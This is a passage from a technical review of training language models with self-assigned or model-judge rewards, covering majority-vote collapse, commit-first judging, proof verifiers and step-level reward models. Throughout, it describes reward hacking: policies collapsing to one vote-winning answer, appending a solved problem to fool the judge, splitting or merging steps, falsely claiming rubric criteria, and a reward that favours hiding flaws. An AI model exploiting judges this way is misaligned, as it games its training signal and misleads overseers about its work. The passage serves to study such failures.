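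After the collapse on DAPO, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 solutions agree. The model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped when accuracy began to fall.

The theorem can't explain this outcome. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, the policy would end up right on every problem where the initial majority was right. A policy can't end up giving the same answer everywhere unless its majority answer changes on most of those problems, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. He and colleagues report checks that support the assumption, but it can't have held throughout their own collapsed runs either, in some of which the accuracy of the rewards fell below 1%. The theorem treats each problem separately, whereas a real policy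 uses the same parameters for all of them and can learn one response that wins the majority vote on every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.001. In the model of three kinds, a policy with a penalty that weak would end up producing almost only subtly flawed solutions, even with the original policy as a fixed reference. Their result is therefore not evidence against a stronger penalty. In a separate study, He and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that this could delay collapse but not reliably prevent it.

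How soon a model collapses may indicate how much it would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They measured it for seven models from three families, using settings that speed up collapse, and got values from 14 to 195. Models with higher values tended to gain more from ordinary training. Full training runs used 5.6 times as many tokens as this test.

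This step of the test requires an answer key because it measures reward accuracy, which compares the policy's self-assigned reward with the true one. They nevertheless describe the test as needing no correct answers. Also, the result concerns majority vote, and their self-judging runs on Countdown did not collapse in this way.

### Why small sets of problems stayed stable

If repetition alone caused collapse, a policy trained on a few problems again and again should collapse first. He and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote on subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step:

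| Problems in the set | Passes through the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

The runs on the three smallest training sets were repeated with different random seeds. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the original of 0.057, about half that of the policy trained on 512.

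He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems leads to local overfitting, in which the policy becomes certain of its answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues give a similar explanation for a run on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, that problem no longer provides a training signal. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree, so training continues to reward a response that works on every problem.

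In a harder test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the answer key, yet the policy improved on two competition benchmarks. Random rewards produce similar gains, and part of the cause may be the same, such as better formatting. A policy can evidently train on wrong labels for a few problems without harming its performance on other problems, but the gain doesn't mean that it learned anything from those labels.

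Training on any one of six problems whose rewards were mostly wrong also led the policy to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. However, those two were the ones the policy had learned to solve when it trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct. A random selection of problems might give a weaker result.

This protection may not extend to a judge with a consistent bias. A wrong majority answer belongs to one problem, so the policy can memorise it. A judge that accepts the same type of false step in every problem rewards an error that the policy can reuse, and a small training set might contain enough examples to teach it. Twelve verdicts were enough for the capitals of former states. He and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set with a written judge.

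### Stored labels and stored scores

Storing the labels can keep the judge from drifting. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model, stored the winning answers and trained the policy on them. Training was much more stable than with votes from the changing policy, and performance was about the same. The stored answers still contained the original model's mistakes, but a policy that gave the same answer to every problem would no longer earn the maximum reward.

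Unlike a stored verdict on a particular derivation, which applies only to that text, a stored answer can grade new solutions, so the policy continues to explore. Because the answer key is fixed, its error rate on each problem is either zero or one. The key worked well because the original majority was right often enough, but like any majority vote, it would not help with proofs.

Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed collapse, which had not appeared after three passes, and worked about as well as training on all of DAPO with an answer key. Choosing the problems with the largest majorities worked too, so the selection required no labels. Checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO also let Shafayat and colleagues stop training near its peak.

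Evidence on stored verdicts from a written judge is less direct. In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had models play seven text-based games and predict the reward for each action as they chose it. The researchers stored these predictions with the record of play and reused them in later prompts, in summaries, or to choose which actions to train on. The models did not see the games' true scores.

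Across 116,117 steps of play, seven commercial models were often too optimistic about the reward they would earn. In a chess-based game, they predicted a positive reward for an action that earned none on 36.5% of steps. In Trust Evolution, a game of cooperation and betrayal, they did so on 29.1% of steps. The correlation between prediction accuracy and improvement at the next test was −0.01. Short blocks of play and changing test scores may have hidden a weak link, but judging individual steps accurately was not enough to ensure progress.

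In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues updated Qwen3-8B 19 times using records of its play. In Trust Evolution, its score reached 30, up from 0, and was above its starting level after 18 of the 19 updates. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there, so the damage lasted but did not build up over repeated updates. The drop may have come from unreliable self-judging, overfitting, or the difference between the easier training games and the harder test games. Shi and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

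### When replay favours surprising results

A system that stores experience must also choose how often to reuse each item. Prioritised replay, an established method in other kinds of reinforcement learning, reuses an item more often if its outcome differed greatly from the system's prediction. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) examine how this method reuses rare, surprising outcomes too often when the same action can lead to different outcomes.

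One of their tests offers a choice between a safe action worth 2 and a risky one that gives a reward of 100 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average. Suppose the system has stored 100 risky attempts, one of which succeeded, and predicts the correct value of 1. The prediction error is 99 for the success and 1 for each failure. Their experiments set replay rates in proportion to these errors raised to the power 0.6, so the success would account for 13.7% of replays instead of 1%. Without further correction, the risky action would appear to be worth 13.7.

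The usual correction gives frequently replayed items less weight, but the experiments applied it only partially at first. With the correction at its initial strength, the risky action would still appear to be worth about 5, more than the safe one. The system eventually learned to choose the safe action, but averaged over training, it did so in 61% of tests. The average was 98% when Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof first chose an action by priority and then drew one of its stored outcomes at random.

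These experiments used small games and no language models, so they offer only an analogy. A similar bias could arise if a training run replayed its most surprising acceptances more often. If the policy almost never solves a problem, an accepted solution to it would be very surprising and have a high chance of being wrong. Sampling at random from all the stored solutions to that problem, as Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof did with outcomes, would restore the actual acceptance rate but would not correct wrong verdicts.

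### One overrated action

The closest example of a single misjudged class growing during training also comes from text games. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model navigated a simulated house and cooked a meal. After each game, it marked each of its actions as useful or not. These marks supplemented the game's rewards, which most actions did not earn.

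LLaMA3-8B overrated the command "inventory", which lists the items the player is carrying, marking it as useful 81% of the time. The command made up 8.51% of the model's actions before training and 24.28% after three passes of training with the self-assigned rewards. The model also became overconfident in general, marking up to 60% of its actions as useful.

The completion rate on validation games still rose from 21.7% to 28.5%, slightly above the 27.9% reached by training with the game's rewards alone. A biased self-judgment can therefore provide useful information even if it makes one bad habit more common, especially when training also uses reliable rewards.

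Yao and colleagues then added a reward for realistic self-judgments. The model got the full reward if the share of actions it marked as useful was within 10 percentage points of the share of the task it had completed, and the lowest reward if the difference was 60 points or more. The completion rate rose to 34.7%, and "inventory" made up only 14.34% of actions.

This correction used the game's true score, which a reference-free judge of mathematics doesn't have. It also corrected only the overall rate of approval, so the model could keep overrating one action if it underrated others. The share of "inventory" stayed above its starting level, which is consistent with this possibility, although some increase might have been useful in the game.

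None of these studies tracked a class of flawed derivations, such as those that divide by zero, as training returned to the same problems. Yao and colleagues report the share of "inventory" only before and after training, so even their result doesn't show whether an overrated class grows steadily. In the model of three kinds, once the obvious errors are gone, the ratio of subtly flawed derivations to sound ones grows by the same factor on every pass. Counting both kinds after each pass would test that prediction. Repeating the run with stored verdicts, new verdicts from a frozen judge, and new verdicts from an updated judge would show how much of the growth each kind of replay causes.

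## Judges that must answer the problem first

The judges in the failed runs read the policy's solution before they had their own answer, so a convincing solution could influence how they interpreted the problem. Zhou tested commit-first judging, which is meant to prevent this. The judge first writes its own answer to the problem, and a candidate solution passes only if it reaches the same answer.

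Take the earlier problem of finding all real x and y with x² − 6x = y² − 6y and x + 2y = 12. The candidate divides by x − y and concludes that (0, 6) is the only solution. Commit-first judging would go like this:

1. The judge works through the problem and writes its answer in a fixed form, such as "My answer: (0, 6) and (4, 4)".
2. That answer is now final, whatever the judge thinks of the candidate.
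3. The candidate's answer doesn't match it, so the candidate gets a reward of 0.

The judge never has to notice the division by zero. It only has to avoid making the same mistake.

A recompute prompt tells the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the candidate if it is uncertain. Unlike commit-first judging, it doesn't require the judge to state an answer or to base its score on what it worked out. Blind solving goes further than commit-first judging by hiding the candidate while the judge solves the problem.

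Zhou compared the three using Qwen3-4B as the judge of wrong answers from Qwen3-4B policies trained on their own verdicts:

| Procedure | Candidate in view? | What decides the verdict | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Yes | The judge's score | 71.9% |
| Commit-first | Yes | A match with the judge's answer | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | No | A match with the judge's answer | 1.0% |

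The first two figures come from 128 problems. About 90 of these had wrong answers, so the recompute judge accepted roughly 65 wrong answers and the commit-first judge accepted about one. The blind-solving figure comes from all 1,319 test problems. Committing first also raised the discrimination of a Llama-3.1-8B judge from 0.08 to 0.91.

Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which the candidate solution biases the judge towards its answer. The comparison doesn't isolate anchoring, because the judge also no longer makes the final decision in commit-first judging. The output format may also have mattered. The judge's usual reply was structured, limited to 256 tokens, and listed the score before the explanation. If the recompute judge used the same format, it had little room to solve the problem before scoring.

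Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, provide evidence that a lack of room to reason doesn't fully explain judges' mistakes. Their 11 judges reasoned before giving a verdict, yet whether a judge could solve a question was usually only weakly correlated with whether it judged an answer to that question correctly. After adjusting for whether the answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. When the prompt included the judge's own earlier answer, the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33. The judges evidently had knowledge that they didn't use until it was included in the prompt.

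### The committed answer as a training reward

Zhou also repeated the self-judging experiment with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the false-positive rate below about 1%. The ordinary judge was accepting 89% of wrong answers by the end. Accuracy stayed roughly flat under both rewards.

The result was similar when Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind. The judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers in all three runs. In the one run that Zhou tested on every problem, accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. Blind solving therefore kept false approvals rare, but there is no sign that it improved the policies. Even an answer key had achieved little in such short training.

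### A limit on false acceptances

Suppose the candidate's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only by committing to the same answer, which means that the judge is wrong too. Every false acceptance therefore requires an error by the judge:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems the candidate got wrong

Zhou calls this the independence bound. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the test problems as a judge, from which Zhou derives a ceiling of 7%. The correct ceiling is closer to 8%, because the bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, which was slightly lower than on the rest. The actual rate was far below both because there are many ways to get a number wrong, and the judge's wrong answers seldom matched the policy's.

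The same reasoning gives the true-positive rate. The judge accepts a correct candidate only if it solves the problem itself, so its true-positive rate equals its accuracy on problems the policy got right. If its accuracy is *a* on both sets of problems, its discrimination is at least

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This guarantees positive discrimination once the judge is right more than half the time. Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, where giving a judge its own answer as a reference beat ordinary reasoning once the judge's accuracy passed about 50%. However, their judges still gave the verdict themselves. Lin and colleagues also don't expect the same threshold on other tasks.

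### Detecting the candidate's influence

The bound holds even for a judge that copies the candidate, provided its accuracy is measured with the candidate in view, because a copied wrong answer also counts as the judge's error. If accuracy is instead measured in a separate test without candidates, the bound is guaranteed only if the judge answers the same way with or without them. A false-positive rate above the bound from that test therefore shows that the candidates influenced the judge.

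The recompute judge's rate was 71.9%, which is 64.9 percentage points above the 7% ceiling, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matching answers. Because the judge gave a score instead of matching answers, the excess doesn't show whether the candidate distorted the judge's own solution or the judge never produced one.

A rate below the ceiling doesn't prove that the judge's answer is independent of the candidate. A judge that solves 40% of the problems has a ceiling of 60%, so it could copy half of the wrong candidates and stay under it. A more sensitive test compares how often the judge's answer matches a wrong candidate when the judge can and can't see that candidate. In Zhou's experiments the two rates were almost equal (1.2% and 1.0%), so committing to an answer first seems to have removed nearly all of the candidate's influence on these problems.

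Zhou also converts the excess, Δ, into an amount of information. The excess can't be larger than the average total variation distance between the judge's answers with and without the candidate, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between the two is then at least

2Δ² = 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits

Zhou describes this figure as the mutual information between the candidate and the judge's answer, but that doesn't follow. If each problem comes with only one candidate, the candidate never varies, so the mutual information given the problem is zero even for a judge that always copies the candidate. The figure is valid as a lower bound on how far the candidate shifts the judge's answers, and only if the recompute judge actually solved the problem and compared its answer with the candidate.

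### When the judge gets the task wrong

The bound offers little protection on problems that the judge usually gets wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this with four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs at a time, and the two highest-scoring programs served as the starting point for the next eight, until there were 96. Half of each score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used hidden tests to count the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but were wrong.

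| Task | Highly rated but wrong, ordinary judge (two runs) | Highly rated but wrong, commit-first judge (two runs) | Judge's committed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

Sonnet solved the other two tasks from the first round, so there were no errors for the judge to reward.

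In the interval task, programs had to merge intervals that touch or overlap. The winning program under the ordinary judge also merged intervals one unit apart, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The visible unit tests could not distinguish this program from a correct one. The judge found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The problem disappeared with the commit-first judge, which had written a correct program of its own before judging.

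In the duration task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed text and passed 66.7% of the hidden checks. With the ordinary judge, both runs eventually produced fully correct programs. With the commit-first judge, one run ended at 95.8% and the other at 66.7%, the same score as the judge's own program, while the evaluator gave an average of 0.99. That run had apparently reproduced the judge's mistake. Gozel claims only that this can happen, since it occurred in one run of two.

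This was selection among samples rather than reinforcement learning, so Sonnet's weights did not change. Two correct programs can be written very differently, so comparing them is less exact than matching two numbers, and the bound applies only loosely.

Zhou's best-of-16 programming experiment supports the same conclusion. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap between its approval rate and the unit-test pass rate from 38 points to 23. With Qwen3-1.7B, the gap rose from 59 points to 64. Zhou attributes this increase to the smaller model's own solutions being mostly wrong. Qwen3-1.7B had also written the programs it was judging, so the gap widened in the comparison's only case of self-judging.

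### Testing whether the judge can solve the task

A weaker model can be the better judge of a particular task. When Gozel replaced Opus 4.8 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the ordinary set-up, only 4 of 96 interval programs were highly rated but wrong. To find out why, Gozel had both judges attempt each task three times and ran their programs on the hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task once, Haiku solved it all three times, and neither solved the duration task. This check cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

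Gozel concludes that such a test predicts where commit-first judging is safe. The idea follows from the bound, but three attempts are too few to establish it. A judge that solves a task a third of the time would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so Opus's results on the two tasks are hard to tell apart. Those results also suggest that the perfect result on intervals was partly luck. The judge committed to one program in each of the two runs, and if it succeeds a third of the time, both programs would be right only one time in nine.

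Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, give a larger test of how judging depends on solving. They had GPT-4o choose between a correct and an incorrect response to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer | All questions |
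|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Using its own answer helped GPT-4o judge questions it could answer. It may have hurt on the others, though that drop is within the margin of error. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, so a test of solving before judging should use problems that the policy tends to get wrong. Those problems need an external verifier, even if the rest of the training has none.

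Commit-first judging is rare in standard software. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks, all for tasks where committing to an answer first makes sense, and found none that required it. Nine told the judge to work out the answer while looking at the candidate solution, and a shared typing error shows that all nine come from one prompt. Another 13 supplied a reference answer, which can serve the same purpose if it is reliable, so finding no commit-first judges overstates how vulnerable these tools are. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the exact software versions and files so that others can check the survey.

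### When policy and judge share a misconception

When the judge solves the problem blind, its answer doesn't depend on the candidate solution, but it can still make the same mistakes as the policy. A model that habitually divides by x − y will also do so as the judge. It will then answer (0, 6), accept the flawed solution and reject a correct one that lists both pairs.

Suppose a policy and its judge each solve 930 of 1,000 problems and give identical wrong answers to the other 70. The judge is 93% accurate, but it accepts all 70 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 100%. This is consistent with the bound, because the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong is zero. We therefore can't infer the rate of false acceptances from average accuracy unless the two models' errors are largely unrelated.

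Zhou acknowledges this limitation, which the experiments on word problems mostly avoided because the judge was much more accurate than the policy. Both were Qwen3-4B, but the policy had its reasoning suppressed and was right about 20% of the time, compared with 93% for the judge. When both can reason equally well, the judge will tend to get the same problems wrong as the policy.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, had a higher false-positive rate on their own responses than on other models' responses, which suggests that a model repeats some of its errors when it judges its own work. The difference was especially large when the judge used its own answer as the reference or had no reference. A separate judge avoids this problem only if it makes different mistakes from the model it grades.

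### Comparison with majority vote

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 10%. A copy of the model judges each candidate by solving the problem without seeing the candidate, then rewarding it if the answers match. Each answer's expected reward is then the model's probability of giving it, so the popular wrong answer averages 0.6 and the correct one 0.3. In the earlier model of repeated passes, with β = 0.1, a single pass would reduce accuracy on this problem from 30% to about 2%.

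A model that judges its own solutions by first solving the problem blind is therefore like a majority vote with one voter, and it can likewise reinforce a common wrong answer. This matters most on hard problems, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are much more common.

Majority voting and blind judging differ on problems that the policy never solves. The winner of a majority vote always comes from the policy's own solutions, so at least one wrong solution gets a reward. *TRUER* (2026) audited majority-vote training on MATH500 and found that false positives made up 82% of the reward errors in the final stage. A blind judge may instead give an answer that matches none of the solutions, in which case they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update. The blind judge can also be a stronger model, or the same model with more time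 to think.

Wrong answers from a vote or a judge may do little damage if the errors are unrelated. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated the GRPO updates that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same solutions. After correcting for the choice of problems, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models tested. The wrong votes pushed the model in unrelated directions, so their effects cancelled out over a large batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards also preserved the update's direction, as the theory of evenly spread errors predicts, but flipping the same share for the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions changed it.

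By this account, a judge's occasional arithmetic errors should largely cancel out, but a repeated error such as dividing by zero would not. However, Wilson and colleagues' comparison leaves out problems where the solutions were all correct or all wrong, and when all are wrong, no correct solution competes with a falsely rewarded one. Training with the answer key also still ended with better results than training with votes.

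### Why the answer must be short

Commit-first judging needs a final answer that a program can compare. Even with short answers, a crude comparison would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different and reject a correct solution. Problems with several correct answers are harder. Different expressions can often reach the same Countdown target, and a judge that accepted only its own expression would reject the other valid ones.

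A judge that must answer first also loses any advantage of checking over solving. If it could confirm an integral by differentiating it but can't find the integral itself, it will reject the correct answer. The method is therefore best suited to problems that have a single short answer and no check easier than solving them.

A match also does not show whether the derivation is valid, so even a judge that solves every problem correctly would accept the division by zero in the earlier version with x + 2y = 9. A proof has no final answer to match, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a marking scheme or a set of tests, but leaves this to future research.

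## Training and judging on whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so a judge has to read it and decide whether it is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to do this, then used it to train a prover, a model that writes proofs.

### A judge and a check on its objections

They collected 17,503 proof problems from contest archives, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. They then trained a model with GRPO to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and give a score, without seeing a reference proof. Provided the output had the right format, the judge's reward was

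reward = 1 − |its score − the expert's score|

With this reward, a judge gets full reward for scoring a wrong proof 0 even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. So mathematicians also graded the judge's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades by checking whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade and continued training the judge.

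The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, whose marks were by then part of the reward. The judge's scores were no more accurate than before, so the extra check probably did little to improve the scores that train the prover. It matters more when the prover uses the analyses to revise a proof, or when the analyses help to label new proofs.

Models often reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, along with experts' analyses. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but it both rejected the proof and agreed with the experts about the error in only 55.1%.

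Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert annotations. They tested it on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training, adding one component at a time:

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 76.1% | 27.7 points |
| Trained on verdicts only | 32.7% | 65.5% | 32.8 points |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 27.9% | 66.1% | 38.2 points |
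| + more annotated hard proofs | 20.2% | 56.8% | 36.6 points |
| + repaired proofs as correct examples | 23.0% | 81.4% | 58.4 points |
| + acceptance only if eight passes all accept | 15.0% | 79.4% | 64.4 points |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 20.0% | 63.2% | 43.2 points |

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict lowered the false-positive rate by 4.8 points, equivalent to fewer than five proofs in a test of this size. The largest gain came from balancing the data. The experts had mostly annotated flawed proofs, so the judge had learned to reject proofs too often. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. Other models checked the repairs, so any flawed proof they missed entered the training data labelled as correct.

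The judge also tends to repeat its mistakes across the eight passes. If its verdicts on a proof were independent, a correct proof would pass all eight with probability 0.814⁸, or 19%, and a wrong proof would almost never do so. In fact, 79.4% of correct proofs and 15.0% of wrong ones passed all eight. Most of the judge's false acceptances are therefore on proofs that it accepts every time.

Training a judge may also improve its scores without making it better at recognising valid mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a judge less sensitive to the wording of its prompt and improved its results on proofs, but did not improve its precision on problems with final answers. They infer that current models often reward style or procedure over validity.

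### Rewarding the prover for admitting errors

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the prover starts as a copy of the trained judge. It writes a proof, then evaluates and scores its own work in the same format as the judge. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × judge's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − judge's score|) × meta-verifier's mark

Before this change, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge could easily find flaws. If the meta-verifier gives the self-evaluation full marks, the reward is now:

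| Judge's score for the proof | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

This favours honesty when the judge is right. When the judge misses a flaw, it favours hiding the flaw, because the formula compares the prover's score for its own proof with the judge's score rather than the correct one. If the judge gives a flawed proof 1, a prover that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while a prover that scores itself 1 can get a reward of 1.

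The formula also doesn't reward a prover for expressing the right amount of doubt. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of scoring a proof 1 and otherwise scores it 0. Claiming a score of 1 earns an average of 60% of the self-evaluation reward, compared with 50% for claiming 0.5 and 40% for claiming 0, so the prover does best by claiming full marks.

### Where the human labels enter

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, so the judge needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

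1. The judge writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no valid fault turns up, the label is 1.
5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

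In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give an agreement rate.

Repeated analysis helps with faults that the judge sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a fault, at least one of 16 will find it 97% of the time. But if the judge never detects a kind of fault, the meta-verifier has no objection to review, and the procedure labels the proof as correct. The next judge then trains on that label, which could entrench a class miscalibration over successive rounds, though Shao and colleagues did not test for this.

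The method uses no answer key or proof checker, but it does depend on outside supervision. The judge and the meta-verifier learned from experts' marks what counts as a good proof and a real fault, and people continued to label proofs until the last two rounds. The results are evidence that a model can extend human marking to new proofs, but not that it can learn to judge proofs from its own verdicts alone.

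### Results marked by experts

For the hardest competitions, Shao and colleagues used the trained model to search for proofs. They started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof, then had the model revise the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were up. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

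After training, the judge's approval was evidently still a sign that a proof was correct. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. In Zhou's runs, by contrast, the judge came to accept nearly everything. But it is unclear how much the training contributed, because the search used a great deal of computation and there is no expert-marked run with the same search and a differently trained prover.

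The other comparisons are weaker. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any search on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, but its own final judge graded the proofs. A prover trained to satisfy this kind of judge would probably score higher whether it wrote better proofs or had learned to exploit the judge. The same judge also measured the gains from repeated revision.

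### Marking schemes

A simpler approach gives the judge a marking scheme for each problem. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a 4-billion-parameter model on olympiad proofs. They first fine-tuned the model on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a scheme for each training problem, listing marks for intermediate results, deductions and mistakes that earn nothing. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B used these schemes to give each of 16 proofs per problem a mark out of seven, and the researchers trained the model with GRPO using these marks as the reward.

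| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench (proofs) | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that the policy did more than raise its judge's scores, because these problems have known answers and the policy never trained on answer-only questions. However, part of the gain may have come from reinforcement learning shortening the responses, since the fine-tuned model had often rambled until it reached the length limit.

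Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof tests. An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting Gemini. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini's marks, which were occasionally a little generous. The one large disagreement was over a computation-heavy proof with an algebraic error and many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't consider this exploitation, because other models often tried the same approach. However, errors are easy to miss in a long calculation that the judge doesn't redo, and their model strongly favours such calculations in geometry. The check also compared the evaluator with Gemini rather than with the training judge, so it doesn't rule out flawed proofs that only the training judge would accept.

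Policies did exploit the judge in other runs with marking schemes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses met the marking criteria even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give those responses high scores. To measure how much these claims affected the scores, the researchers had a model re-mark suspicious responses and quote the text that satisfied each criterion. A response lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This check catches a missing derivation but can miss a false one, which may still contain suitable text to quote.

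A better judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on medical and science questions. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, and the stronger judge agreed 92% of the time. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training. Even so, the stronger judge began to give credit for some criteria that the panel still judged unmet.

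### Rewards for single steps

Judging each step separately could avoid reinforcing a false step in an otherwise good solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a step judge without an answer key. Qwen3-32B checked each step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. On 788 steps the researchers marked themselves, these labels were right 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. They then trained a 14B model on this data to explain and judge each step before giving an overall verdict.

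Rahman and colleagues used the judge's overall verdict to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with final answers. The model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key. Random rewards produced no gain. The judge may have done better than the key by rejecting right answers reached through bad reasoning. The policy received only one yes-or-no verdict per solution, so any benefit must have come from better verdicts, although Rahman and colleagues credit the richer feedback in the judge's explanations. The lead over the answer key is uncertain, because on two of the tests, each with 30 problems, it amounted to a single problem.

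They also recorded three ways in which policies exploited the judge:

- **Adding a solved problem.** The policy appended an unrelated problem with a correct solution, and the judge marked that instead. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Strict rules about the format of the answer stopped this.
- **Splitting steps.** One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. A rejected solution with one false step in five would earn 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the four sound steps into 19 would raise this to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 without fixing anything.
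- **Merging steps.** Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. Ten sound steps earned 0.1 each, while the same solution written as a single step earned 1, so the policy put everything in one step.

Their best result came from using the step verdicts only to decide which parts of a solution to update. Training did not reinforce steps marked wrong in accepted solutions or penalise steps marked correct in rejected ones. This raised average accuracy on three of the tests from 41.1% with the overall verdict alone to 44.0%. But without a penalty on steps, the policy wrote such long solutions that the judge marked few steps wrong.

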